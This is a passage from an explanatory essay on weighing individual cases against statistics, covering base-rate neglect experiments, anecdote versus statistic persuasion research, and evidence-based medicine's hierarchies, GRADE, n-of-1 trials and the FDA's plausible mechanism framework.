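A high likelihood ratio is useful only if the doctor has observed the outcome that matters. Extra heartbeats rarely disappear as completely by themselves as they did on encainide, so their disappearance would have had a high likelihood ratio. It was excellent evidence that the drug suppressed extra beats, but not that it prevented deaths. McBride and Lenz observed the harm directly, because they saw the birth defects themselves.

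They also depended on a count that other people had already made. A short-limbed baby was alarming because obstetricians had delivered great numbers of babies and almost never seen one. Neither the cardiologists nor the surgeons who performed tracheotomies in Paris had comparable knowledge of how many of their patients would have died without the treatment. McBride's cases were enough to stop the prescriptions, but his figure of one in five came from a single doctor's patients, and working out which weeks of pregnancy were dangerous took many more cases than he had.

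## 1954 to 2020: How people weigh cases against statistics

François Double argued in 1835 that a doctor at the bedside always knows something about the patient that a group rate leaves out. From the 1950s on, psychologists measured how much that extra knowledge helped. Some compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Others gave people a description of one case and statistics on many cases, then compared their answers with the result of Bayes' rule.

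### Formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would get good grades or a parolee would reoffend. Each study compared an expert, who judged the case as a whole, with a formula or table that combined a few facts about the person in a fixed way. The formula or table matched or beat the expert in almost all of them.

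Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and personal records. A formula that used only the student's school record and one aptitude score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Grove and Meehl's 1996 review covered 136 studies. Formulas were more accurate than experts in 64 of them, roughly equal in 64, and less accurate in 8. The philosophers Bishop and Trout point out that the experts often had more information than the formulas, and conclude that experts making important judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence.

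These studies compared ways of combining evidence. The formulas, like the experts, used facts about the individual, and some included an expert's own ratings. The formulas had the advantage of giving each fact the same weight every time, whereas a counsellor might be swayed by a good interview one day and a bad test score the next.

Meehl also described when to abandon the formula. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, but any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate.

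Bayes' rule shows how strong such a fact has to be. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go out. A new fact makes staying home more likely only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays in as on evenings when he goes out. A fresh fracture easily meets this condition. If he has a mild headache instead, and headaches are twice as common on his evenings at home, the odds fall only to 4.5 to 1, so he will probably still go out.

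In practice, experts tend to find too many exceptions like the broken leg. If a formula gets 80% of its yes-or-no predictions right, an expert who reverses some of them improves the results only if the formula was wrong in more than half of those cases. That means finding cases where the formula fails at more than two and a half times its usual rate. A broken leg justifies overriding the formula because anyone can check it and nobody disputes that it keeps people from going out. A clinician's feeling that a patient is different usually has neither advantage. But a formula can only be built from past cases with known outcomes, and nobody had a formula for thalidomide in 1961.

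### Lawyers and engineers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 that the descriptions were of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative 45-year-old who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

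It's hard to say how strongly an interest in puzzles points to engineering, but the experiment doesn't depend on it. The description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, so only the prior odds differ:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44

For any description, the odds given by the second group, which was told there were many engineers, should be 5.44 times those given by the first group, which was told there were few. If the first group gives Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should give him about 84%. But the average estimate across the five descriptions was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

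Participants had understood the base rates. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man without describing him, people correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. But one of the five descriptions was of Dick, a married 30-year-old with no children who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. None of this helps to tell whether he is a lawyer or an engineer, so the answers should again have been 30% and 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%, so participants' estimates were less accurate with a useless description than with none.

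Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. In another of their studies, 114 psychology graduate students read a description of Tom W., an orderly and rather cold student who liked puns and science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. Their rankings correlated at 0.97 with other people's rankings of how similar Tom was to typical students in each field. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education together had nearly three times as many students as computer science.

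The graduate students didn't even trust the description. It came from a type of personality test that they thought would identify the right field of study only 23% of the time. The less reliable the evidence about a person, the closer predictions should be to the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people follow this rule by telling one group that predictions from such descriptions were right 55% of the time, and another group 27%. The second group was less confident but relied no more on the base rates.

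### The cab and the positive test

The cab problem replaces the personality sketch with a witness whose reliability is known. In the version from *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that under similar conditions the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

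Imagine 100 such accidents, with cabs in the same proportions as in the city.

| | Witness says Blue | Witness says Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab is Blue | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Cab is Green | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right in 12 of them, so the probability of Blue is 12/29, or 41%. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result, since prior odds of 15/85 times a likelihood ratio of 80/20 gives odds of 12/17. The witness's report is valuable because it raises the probability from 15% to 41%, but Blue is still the less likely colour.

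Most people give a much higher answer. The median and the most common response are both 80%. In Bar-Hillel (1977), *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, 36% of participants answered 80% and only about 10% came close to 41%. Bar-Hillel explains that people take the witness's being right 80% of the time to mean there is an 80% chance that the witness is right this time. But that 80% is an average over both colours, and we know which colour the witness named. According to the table, the witness is right 96% of the time when saying "Green" (68 of 71) and 41% of the time when saying "Blue".

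Doctors make the same mistake. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 20 junior doctors, 20 senior doctors and 20 medical students at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if you know nothing about their symptoms. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Tversky and Kahneman report that almost half answered 95%, and that the average answer was 56%. The right answer is about 2%, which only 11 of the 60 gave. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so about one in 51 positive results is correct, assuming the test never misses a case.

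The doctors might have done less harm with real patients than this suggests, because doctors usually order a test when something seems wrong. If one in five of the patients they send for this test has the disease, a positive result means an 83% chance of having it, so an answer of 95% is too high but not absurd. The same answer would be badly wrong when screening healthy people, because their base rate is much lower.

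### When people do use base rates

People do use base rates in some versions of these problems. Tversky and Kahneman changed the cab problem so that the two companies were the same size but Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the median response fell from 80% to 60%. People could explain the statistic by supposing that Green's drivers were reckless, which made it seem relevant to this accident.

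Tversky and Kahneman also describe an experiment by the psychologist Icek Ajzen in which people estimated the chance that a student had passed an exam. Estimates were 34 percentage points higher when people were told that 75% of the class had passed than when they were told that 75% had failed. The difference was only 12 points when the 75% came from a researcher who had deliberately chosen to interview mostly students who passed or mostly students who failed. Tversky and Kahneman think the two kinds of figure should have had roughly the same effect. A reader might reasonably disagree, because the class's pass rate reflects how hard the exam was, while the researcher's figure describes only the sample. The sample's pass rate is a base rate for the individual student only if that student came from the sample.

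Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank evidence by how relevant it seems and combine two items only when they seem equally relevant. To test this, she replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, and said that intercoms were four times as common in the smaller company's cabs. This evidence is exactly as informative as the witness's report, but it is a statistic about the companies, not an observation of the cab's colour. The median answer was 48%, much closer to 41%.

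How people learn the base rate also matters. The descriptions of lawyers and engineers were not a random sample, and a participant who suspected this had a reason to disregard the stated 30/70 split. When Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, their estimates were closer to Bayes' rule than to complete neglect of the base rate. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues likewise found, in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how a sample was produced and where chance played a part.

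In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler argued that researchers had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. Most experiments found that base rates had some influence, such as the 5-point difference in the lawyer–engineer study. He also argued that textbook problems give people a single base rate they know is correct, while real base rates are often out of date, unreliable or taken from the wrong group. In the cab problem, for example, each company's share of cabs in the whole city may differ from its share on the street where the accident happened at night.

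Given Koehler's criticism, "people ignore base rates" is too strong a claim, but the evidence that people underweight them has held up. Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights* that most demonstrations use very low base rates, and that Stengård, Juslin, Hahn and van den Berg (2022) tested a much wider range. Stengård and colleagues also found neglect, but some participants ignored the base rate almost entirely while others used it almost fully. An average answer halfway between these two groups may therefore describe hardly any of the participants.

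Gigerenzer (1991) objected to the standard researchers used to call these answers errors. On one long-standing view, probabilities are frequencies in a series of events, so a single cab doesn't have a probability of being Blue and no answer can be wrong. This objection doesn't help a court or a doctor who has to decide about one cab or one patient, but it did suggest asking the questions in terms of frequencies.

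Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people 15 problems like the positive-test question, either in percentages or in natural frequencies, which are simple counts of cases such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". People reasoned correctly in 16% of problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. The counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate. In the cab table, one only needs to compare 12 with 17. With percentages, one has to calculate

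0.15 × 0.80 / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20)

So some of the apparent neglect of base rates is difficulty with arithmetic, but that can't explain all of it. More than half of the answers were still wrong when the problems used natural frequencies, and people answered 50% to the question about Dick, which required no arithmetic.

### Strength and weight

Earlier experiments by the psychologist Ward Edwards and others had found what looks like the opposite error. People who saw long series of draws from a bag of coloured chips changed their minds too little. One explanation for both results, from Griffin and Tversky (1992), is that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how well the writer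 knows the candidate.

A coin problem shows the difference. Suppose a coin lands on one side three times in five on average, but you don't know which side. After h heads and t tails, the odds that it favours heads are

(0.6/0.4)^(h − t) = 1.5^(h − t)

The odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. Three heads in three spins and 18 heads in 33 spins both have a difference of three, so both give odds of 3.4 to 1, or 77%. But three out of three looks much more convincing than 18 out of 33. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a research report containing an early version of the paper, describes how people were too confident when a small sample was lopsided and not confident enough when a large sample was nearly even.

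The same report describes overconfidence and underconfidence outside games of chance. A group of 111 students predicted events over the next two weeks, such as the results of football games and television ratings. They were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted how they themselves would answer an opinion poll months later. They were 81% confident on average and right 87% of the time. Griffin and Tversky suggest that the students had much weightier evidence about themselves than about the events but didn't adjust their confidence enough.

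One patient's complete recovery after taking a new drug is strong evidence with little weight. A large trial that finds a benefit of five percentage points has much more weight but looks unimpressive. If Griffin and Tversky are right, people will overreact to the recovery and underreact to the trial for the same reason.

### One vivid case

People can also generalise from a case even after learning that it is unusual. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people an unflattering story about a woman who had been on welfare for many years. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, some readers learned that she was typical of people on welfare, others learned that she was atypical, and a control group learned neither. The story made readers think less of welfare recipients in general, whether or not they knew that she was atypical. A companion study using a filmed interview with either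 a humane or a brutal prison guard had a similar result.

In those studies, people could have learned something new from the case. Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater (2019) ruled this out in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*. They told participants about a trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had helped 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some participants then read about Jamie, a patient in the same trial whose headaches had continued. The 87.3% figure already counted Jamie among the 127 patients the injections had not helped, so her story should not have changed participants' judgment of the treatment.

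Jamie's story made people noticeably less likely to believe that B-12 worked. It also made them less willing to try it or give it to a child, although the effect on trying it was unclear when Jaramillo and colleagues repeated the experiment. Adding a patient with a good result did little to restore belief. In a third experiment, with 1,539 participants, the researchers displayed the trial's results as a grid of small figures to make the successes easier to see. This raised people's opinion of the treatment but didn't cancel the effect of the story.

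Jamie's story would have deserved a little weight if she had been outside the trial. Even if the trial rate were treated as worth only 100 observations, one new failure would lower the estimated success rate from 87.3% to 86.4%. Participants may have made two separate mistakes, counting her case twice and giving it too much weight.

### Which kind of evidence persuades

A story doesn't always persuade more people than a statistic. Hoeken (2001), in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, cites an earlier count of 19 experiments in which anecdotes were more persuasive in 13, statistics in two, and neither in the other four. But the anecdotes in such experiments are usually more vivid than the statistics, and when researchers made both equally vivid, the statistics were more persuasive.

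Hoeken tested this with 324 readers of an invented newspaper article about a Dutch town, Doetinchem, whose mayor wanted to build a cultural centre. Each reader saw one of three arguments that it would make a profit within four years:

- a similar centre in Groningen had done so
- 27 centres in various towns had done so on average
- local conditions were favourable, including a nearby cinema having burnt down

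Readers rated the three arguments about equally vivid. On a seven-point scale, they rated the likelihood of a profit at 4.17 after the statistics, 3.67 after the Groningen example and 3.62 after the local reasons.

The anecdote was at a disadvantage because Hoeken had deliberately chosen a poor comparison. Groningen is much larger than Doetinchem and has a university. The statistics also came from an independent organisation, while the mayor supplied the example and had an interest in the outcome. The result still shows that readers can discount a weak anecdote without prompting, because they rated the chance of profit before anyone asked them to assess the argument.

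Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined the results of 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally involved, because the threat was severe, the subject was health or the consequences would fall on the readers themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when the stakes were low or affected other people. This fits both the headache trial and the cultural centre. It also means that patients choosing their own treatment are especially likely to give a single case too much weight.

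Clear statistics can have a strong effect in other settings. In an experiment from *Integration of Anecdotal Evidence with Ambiguous and Non-Ambigious Statistical Evidence* (Saydır and Boduroglu, 2026), people read anecdotes about racehorses, then received statistics and placed bets. The statistics heavily influenced their bets, but less so when their implications for the breed in question were unclear.

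### What people remember a day later

Most of these experiments measured beliefs immediately. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured them again after a day. For each of three imaginary products, participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. For one product they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they read a story about a single review, such as Justin's bad evening at a sushi restaurant with stale fish and a rude waiter. For the third they received no further information. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

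After a day, the effect of the stories on people's estimates had shrunk by 33% on average, and the effect of the statistics by 73%. If a story and a statistic had each moved an estimate by 20 points at first, the story's effect would be about 13 points the next day and the statistic's about 5. A person who gave both kinds of evidence sensible weights at first could therefore be relying mainly on the story a day later.

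Forgetting explains most of the gap. Participants failed to recall the information in 39% of cases when it was a story and 73% when it was a statistic. When they remembered what kind of evidence they had seen and whether it was favourable, the effects of stories and statistics lasted about equally well. Graeber and colleagues argue that statistics are easy to confuse with one another, while a story has details that set it apart. The gap grew when they increased the number of products from one to three and then to six. It shrank when they asked people to imagine a typical review alongside the statistic.

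Stories can also keep influencing people's beliefs after a correction. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that, once corrected, false numbers had little or no effect on beliefs, but false stories still had a substantial effect. This effect disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone, so people seem to retain the stories' positive or negative content.

### When an anecdote is the rational choice for a persuader

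Campaigners often use anecdotes, and *Anecdotes or Statistics?* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2026) shows that they can have good reason to do so even when their audience makes no errors. In the paper's model, an advocate wants to convince sceptical citizens to support a policy that affects people differently, though similar people tend to get similar results. A statistic about everyone influences all citizens more strongly than one person's experience does, but individual experiences vary more than averages, so an anecdote has a better chance of being extremely good.

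Suppose, for example, that each citizen expects to lose 5 points from the policy and will support it only if that expectation rises above zero. Individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average correlation between citizens' results is 0.5. The average result across all citizens then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If every citizen's expectation moves one for one with that average, there is a 24% chance that the average will be high enough for them to support the policy.

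Suppose the advocate instead presents one person's result. A citizen whose results correlate with that person's at 0.9 has a 29% chance of being won over, but a citizen with a correlation of 0.3 has only a 5% chance. The advocate should choose the anecdote if they need to convince only people similar to its subject, and the statistic if they need to convince everybody. If the advocate can choose how many people to average over, Bardhi and Bobkova find that the best evidence is a local statistic, which covers somewhat more people than the advocate has to convince. When the advocate has to convince only a very small group, the local statistic is almost an anecdote.

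## 1992 to 2026: Ranking evidence by study design, and the exceptions

By the early 1990s randomized trials were routine, but many doctors still learned what to expect from a disease or a drug by asking a senior colleague. Evidence-based medicine began as an attempt to change that. Its supporters ranked kinds of evidence by how well each guards against error. Over the next thirty years, they and their critics worked out when an observation should count for more than its rank suggests.

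### The 1992 programme

The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, made up mostly of doctors at McMaster University in Canada, announced the programme in a medical journal in 1992. Their paper, *Evidence-Based Medicine*, begins with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure. His brain scan is normal, and he wants to know how likely he is to have another.

In the old way, the junior doctor tells the patient what a senior doctor told her, that his risk of another seizure is high, and he goes home vaguely worried. In the new way, she spends half an hour and $2.68 on a computer search and finds a study that followed patients after a first seizure. She can then tell him that his risk is 43 to 51% over the next year and 51 to 60% over three years, and that it will probably be below 20% once he has gone 18 months without a seizure.

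The senior doctor wasn't wrong, but "high" could mean 30% or 90%. Few doctors see enough first seizures, or follow those patients long enough, to learn how far the risk falls after 18 months.

The group rejected the assumption that "unsystematic observations" are a valid way to learn about prognosis, tests and treatments, but it considered clinical experience a necessary part of becoming a competent doctor, especially in diagnosis. It also accepted that many aspects of practice would never be adequately tested. It valued a hospital's own results if staff recorded them consistently and guarded against bias. For example, a local ultrasound specialist may be far more accurate than the published average, which would then be the wrong figure to use.

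The group also considered biological theory necessary but not sufficient, and the heart-rhythm drugs had recently shown why. Teachers were supposed to tell students what each decision was based on. In one example, a patient has a 4% risk of a major vascular event in the year after a heart attack. Pooled trials suggest that aspirin reduces this risk by a quarter, or one percentage point, so doctors have to treat 100 such patients to prevent one event. In another, a doctor prescribes ten days of antibiotics for pneumonia and admits that the number is arbitrary because no one has studied the question systematically.

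The group had no proof that its programme made patients healthier. It cited a study in which McMaster graduates knew more about current treatment of high blood pressure than graduates of a traditional school. Otherwise it relied on a rationale it found compelling, though it acknowledged that compelling rationales had often been misleading.

### Sackett's definition

Some doctors feared that the programme would replace judgment with fixed rules. David Sackett, a member of the 1992 group who had moved to Oxford, answered them in *Evidence based medicine* (Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1996). The paper's definition of evidence-based medicine, which is still in use, is the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. Under this definition, doctors should combine research with their own expertise, which includes skill in diagnosis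 and in finding out what a patient wants. They also need that expertise to decide whether a study applies to the patient.

Sackett and colleagues added that the best kind of study depends on the question. To find out how accurate a test is, researchers should give it to a range of patients who might have the disease. To find out what happens after a first seizure, they should follow patients from an early point in the illness. Randomized trials are for questions about treatment, but not all of those questions need one. For example, a trial isn't needed to show that a treatment works if it saves patients with an otherwise fatal disease.

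The definition doesn't specify how much weight to give expertise when it conflicts with a trial. A doctor could overrule good evidence on a hunch and call it expertise, and the studies that followed Meehl's work suggest that experts would do this too often.

### The evidence hierarchy

An evidence hierarchy is a ranking of study designs by how well they guard against error. A Canadian task force published an early one in 1979, and researchers have since proposed more than 80. A typical version for questions about treatment looks like this:

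| Rung, from the top | What researchers do | Why it ranks above the next rung |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review of randomized trials | Find and combine all the trials on a question | One trial may be a fluke, or the only one a reader happened to find |
| Randomized trial | Assign treatments by chance | Patients who choose a treatment differ from those who don't |
| Cohort study | Follow treated and untreated people over time | Researchers record the treatment before anyone knows the outcome |
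| Case–control study | Compare the past treatments of people with and without an outcome | It has a comparison group |
| Case series or case report | Describe one or more patients | It at least records what happened to somebody |
| Expert opinion or biological theory | Reason from general knowledge | |

Systematic reviews, at the top of the ranking, protect against selective reading. If twenty teams each test a useless drug, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. A doctor who reads only that trial will think the drug does something, but a reviewer who finds all twenty won't.

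Hormone replacement therapy shows why randomized trials rank above cohort studies. In observational studies, women who took hormones after menopause had much less heart disease than women who didn't. Later randomized trials did not show this protection. Women who chose the treatment tended to be healthier and better off to begin with, and larger observational studies would not have removed that difference.

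Lenz's thalidomide study resembled a case–control study, a design that is efficient when an outcome is rare. The design's main weaknesses are that mothers of affected babies may search their memories harder than other mothers do, and that researchers may choose an unsuitable comparison group.

The ranks describe how prone each study design is to error in general. They don't account for the size of an effect or whether a study measured the outcome that patients care about. Some hierarchies therefore include exceptions. The 2009 hierarchy from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks "all or none" evidence near the top. Evidence is "all or none" when every patient died before the treatment existed and some now survive, or when some patients used to die and none do now.

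### GRADE

In 2000 an international group began developing a more flexible system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organizations now use or endorse it, including the World Health Organization. GRADE's users rate their certainty in the whole body of evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means they are confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.

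Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then adjust the rating:

| Finding | Usual change |
|---|---|
| The studies have flaws that could bias the result | Down 1 or 2 levels |
| Their results conflict for no clear reason | Down 1 or 2 |
| They cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question | Down 1 or 2 |
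| The range of plausible effects is too wide | Down 1 or 2 |
| Unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished | Down 1 |
| The effect is large (risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5) | Up 1 |
| The effect is very large (above 5 or below 0.2) | Up 2 |
| Larger doses have larger effects | Up 1 |
| The remaining biases would tend to hide the effect | Up 1 |

Evidence about the same drug can get different ratings for different outcomes. The trials of ACE inhibitors are strong evidence about cough. Their evidence about angioedema would probably lose one level for its wide confidence interval, and perhaps another because the trials were so short. The rating of observational evidence showing a risk ratio of 13, as with thalidomide, could rise from low to high if the studies had no serious flaws.

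GRADE also rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A guideline panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients will otherwise die and the treatment is unlikely to make things worse.

### Effects too large to need a trial

People have long held that some effects are so dramatic that no trial is needed, but this idea is hard to apply without defining "dramatic". In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) proposed comparing the effect with the expected course of the condition, as an engineer compares a signal with background noise.

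One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother blocks the child's clear nostril and blows into the mouth. The bead came out. Suppose it had been stuck for two hours, which is 720 periods of ten seconds, and that the kiss took ten seconds. The rate ratio is the rate of success during treatment divided by the rate without it:

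(1/1) ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440

The bead never came out by itself in those two hours. Counting zero successes would make the ratio infinite, so Glasziou and colleagues count half a success instead. They put the probability that the bead would come out by chance during the treatment period at 1 in 720.

People are more likely to report successes than failures, so 1,440 is probably too high. But even if each reported success stood for a hundred attempts, the ratio would still be about 14. Glasziou and colleagues found only one case series, in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children, and they thought this was enough to recommend it without a randomized trial.

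They suggest two conditions for accepting an effect without a trial: a probability below 1% that chance produced it, and a rate ratio above about 10. The second condition is there because of confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated patients differ in something else that affects the outcome. Suppose a hidden trait multiplies the chance of recovery by R, and a share p₁ of treated patients and p₀ of untreated patients have it. A useless treatment will then appear to have a ratio of

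[1 + p₁(R − 1)] / [1 + p₀(R − 1)]

With R = 5, p₁ = 80% and p₀ = 20%, the false ratio is 2.3. Even with R = 20, it is only 3.4. To produce a ratio of 10, the trait would have to make recovery at least ten times as likely and be at least ten times as common among treated patients. Doctors would usually have noticed such a trait. A ratio of 2 is much easier to produce by accident, and Glasziou and colleagues note that the misleading results for hormone replacement therapy were about that size.

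The threshold also limits which conditions can supply this kind of evidence. If a share q of patients would improve without treatment in the same period, the ratio can't exceed 1/q, because at most all of the treated patients can improve. For a cough that clears in 80% of people within a month, the highest possible ratio is 1.25. The ratio can exceed 10 only when fewer than one patient in ten improves without treatment. Glasziou and colleagues therefore rank conditions by how predictable they are, from stable ones such as birthmarks to possible future events such as strokes.

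A large ratio doesn't show how a treatment compares with a good alternative. One operation for severe heartburn reduced the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20. Glasziou and colleagues conclude that the operation obviously works, but that doctors still need trials to find out whether it works better than drugs.

### Trials in a single patient

Many chronic complaints fluctuate too much to meet the threshold, but a patient can still learn a great deal from an n-of-1 trial, in which they switch repeatedly between treatments in random order. The most informative version compares a drug with an identical-looking placebo, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which. After each pair of periods, one on the drug and one on the placebo, the patient says which was better.

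If the drug does nothing, the patient has a 50% chance of preferring it in each pair. The chance of preferring it in all of five pairs is then 1/2⁵, or about 3%, and for seven pairs it is below 1%. In Bayesian terms, if patients prefer a drug that works in 90% of pairs, each preference for it has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and five in a row multiply the odds that it works by about 19.

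Most of the difference comes from blinding, and the patient has the same number of experiences with or without it. Suppose the patient knows which pill is the drug and expects it to help. They might then prefer the drug in 95% of pairs if it works and 80% if it doesn't, so five preferences in a row would multiply the odds that it works by only 2.4.

The SAMSON trial, which Wood, Howard and colleagues published in 2020, applied this method to side effects. It enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, because of symptoms such as muscle pain. Over a year they took a statin for four months, a placebo for four and nothing for four, in random order, and scored their symptoms every day. The average symptom score was 16.3 out of 100 in statin months, 15.4 in placebo months and 8.0 in months without tablets.

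The patients were right that they felt worse when they took the tablets. But about 90% of the increase in symptoms also occurred with the placebo, so for most of them the statin itself was not the cause. They couldn't have learned this from ordinary stopping and restarting, because they always knew when they were taking a tablet. Six months after the trial, half were taking statins again.

N-of-1 trials suit lasting conditions, such as chronic pain, when the treatment's effects begin and end quickly. They are slow when effects linger. Testing whether an ACE inhibitor is causing a patient's cough, for example, could take more than two years with five pairs of periods on and off the drug. For questions about common harms, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 hierarchy puts an n-of-1 trial in the patient concerned at the top level.

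### Case reports and unexpected harms

In a 2001 article, the Dutch epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke defended case reports, arguing that they are how medicine discovers things nobody was looking for, including new diseases and side effects. Researchers can design a trial only for a question that someone has already thought of. Vandenbroucke later suggested that medicine needs two hierarchies of evidence, one for evaluating treatments, with randomized trials at the top, and one for discovery, with the order reversed and case reports first.

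Trials are particularly weak at detecting rare harms. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives it to 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that it injures none of them. If it did injure one, the injury would be easy to dismiss as coincidence.

Vandenbroucke also argued that observational evidence is more trustworthy for unexpected harms than for benefits. Doctors give a treatment to the patients they expect it to help, which biases any comparison of treated and untreated patients. But they can't select patients by their risk of a side effect that no one knows about. The obstetricians who prescribed thalidomide, for example, had no reason to give it to women whose babies were already at risk of limb defects.

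This is a good argument for taking case reports seriously, but not for believing all of them. Loke, Price and colleagues followed up suspected drug reactions and reported in 2006 that later research had properly examined only a small minority of them. A doctor can act on a warning before it is confirmed if stopping the drug does little harm, as it did with a sedative. If the drug is keeping the patient alive, the same warning may justify only closer monitoring.

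### Whether the average applies to this patient

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a well-run trial shows only that a treatment worked in the people who took part, or in her phrase, that it "works somewhere". Doctors need to know whether it will work for their own patients. That depends on whether the other conditions the treatment needs, which she calls support factors, are also present.

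Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate this with a nutrition programme that taught mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu how to feed their children better. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little success. One explanation is that the Bangladeshi mothers often didn't control the food, because men bought it and mothers-in-law shared it out. More precise results from Tamil Nadu would not have revealed this.

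Suppose a drug improves a score by 10 points in patients with some trait and lowers it by 5 in everyone else. In a trial where 60% of patients have the trait, the average effect is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, a gain of 4 points. In a clinic where 20% have it, the average is a loss of 2 points. Randomization makes the 4-point estimate trustworthy for the trial's patients, but it doesn't make the estimate apply to the clinic's patients.

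Supporters of evidence-based medicine had partly conceded this from the start. The 1992 group noted that most patients would not have qualified for the trial their doctor wants to apply to them, for instance because they are too old or too ill. It recommended using knowledge of the disease to judge whether the trial's result applies to them.

Statisticians reply more exactly by predicting the effect for each patient. In a 2020 statement, Kent and colleagues recommended starting with the patient's risk without treatment. Relative effects often vary less between patients than absolute effects do. If aspirin cuts the risk of a vascular event by a quarter, it lowers the risk of a patient who starts at 20% by 5 percentage points, and that of a patient who starts at 0.4% by 0.1 points. If aspirin also caused serious bleeding in 0.5% of patients, the first patient should probably take it and the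 second should not.

Predicting which patients will have a different relative effect is much harder, because a trial contains many possible subgroups and some will look unusual by chance. ISIS-2, a large trial of aspirin after heart attacks, illustrated this in 1988 with an analysis by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra and strongly beneficial for everyone else. A doctor who trusted these subgroup results would have withheld a life-saving drug from a sixth of patients.

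Cartwright is right that a trial alone can't justify a prediction about one patient, but this doesn't make the doctor's impression a better basis for one. The trial average is a sensible starting point unless the doctor has a reason, from other data or well-understood biology, to think that a specific difference between the patient and the people in the trial changes the effect. Some differences will remain unmeasured, and for those the patient's own response to treatment may be the only evidence.

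### Individualized gene therapies

Some patients have a mutation that almost nobody shares, so there is no group to randomize. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his mutation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had to decide what evidence could justify approving such drugs.

In February 2026, the FDA issued a draft of *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. Under this framework, a developer should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, design a therapy to act on it, and know how the disease progresses in untreated patients. The developer should then confirm that the therapy reached its target and show that patients improved. The FDA expects that one small, well-controlled study could be enough if other evidence supports it, such as laboratory data on how the drug works.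 Developers also have to explain why a randomized trial isn't feasible.

The control in such a study can be the patient's own past or the known course of the disease. The FDA accepts a comparison with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment when the effect is "dramatic or self-evident", follows treatment quickly and is unlikely to have occurred spontaneously. This is close to the rule that Glasziou and colleagues proposed, but without a numerical threshold. When patients decline slowly, the FDA wants much better data on untreated patients. It also advises developers to start recording a patient's condition as soon as they identify the patient, while they are still making the drug, so that they have a baseline.

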